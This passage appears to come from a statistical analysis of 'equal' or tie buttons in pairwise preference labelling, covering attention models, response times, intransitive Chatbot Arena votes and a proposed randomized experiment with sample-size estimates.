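Here α is the highest acceptable chance of getting the direction wrong. With a gap Δ of 2 and α at 5%, the minimum is 2 answers when β is 1 and 82 when β is 0.1. The formula depends only on the product βΔ, so a large difference that people barely notice produces the same answers as a small one they examine closely.

Applying this model to "equal" is an inference and needs an extra assumption about when people press the button. Suppose they follow the threshold model with δ = 1 but perceive the gap as βΔ, and the true gap is either 0 or 4 with equal probability.

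| Attention β | "Equal" if the gap is 0 | "Equal" if the gap is 4 | Chance that the gap is 0, given "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 4% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 45% | 51% |
| 0 | 46% | 46% | 50% |

An "equal" answer is strong evidence here if the person was attentive and worthless if they weren't, but the 0.5 label pulls a correctly predicted gap of 4 towards zero equally strongly in both cases.

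A forced choice would not solve this problem, because random picks have the same average effect on training as labels of 0.5. Discarding the pair would avoid the damage, but only if one can tell which answers were careless. The equal button is an easy answer to a tiring question, and it does extra harm if that tempts people to stop looking. Xing's argument doesn't settle whether this happens.

Response times could help to identify careless "equal" answers. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A considered "equal" answer should therefore be relatively slow, so a very quick one may be careless. However, the participants had no "equal" button, and they were judging angles rather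 than behaviour.

Participants also varied greatly in how well they saw differences in angle. The same difference affected the most sensitive participant's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive participant's. One person can therefore answer "equal" for a much wider range of differences than another.

Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. If attention varies between pairs, results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A more than any single ranking allows. When Xing excluded ties, which were 31% of the votes, such patterns made up 4.2% of the variation between pairs, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). When Xing counted ties as half-wins, the result was no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.06).

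Xing suggests that a large number of uninformative ties diluted the pattern. This is possible, but counting each tie as half a win pulls every pair towards an even result, whatever the reason for the ties. The test therefore cannot show whether the people who declared ties were inattentive. The circular patterns could also come from combining different voters and questions.

### Nobody assigned the tie option at random

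Knox and colleagues let all their subjects answer "same", and all the arena voters could declare a draw. The records therefore cannot show what these people would have chosen without that option, or whether those choices would have been better than guesses.

Comparing these datasets with others that required a winner would not help much, because the people, questions and models would all differ, and any of these could explain a difference in the quality of the answers. Arena users also choose their own questions and can leave without voting, so their votes may leave out many of the cases where they were least sure.

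A fairly small experiment could fill the gap. Researchers would collect pairs with a known better option and show the equal button for a random half of the questions. In the earlier calculation for simulated users, 73% of forced choices were right, compared with 80% of strict preferences from users who could also answer "equal". Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 570 strict preferences in each half. If people answer "equal" 35% of the time when the button is available, that half needs about 880 questions, which brings the total to 1,450. At the pace of the driving experiment, judging them all would take about three hours. The researchers should spread the questions over many people, and would need somewhat more questions if each person's answers resemble one another.

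The same experiment could test whether the button makes people careless. If it doesn't, people should rarely choose "equal" for pairs with an obvious difference, and they should spend as long looking at those pairs with the button as without it.
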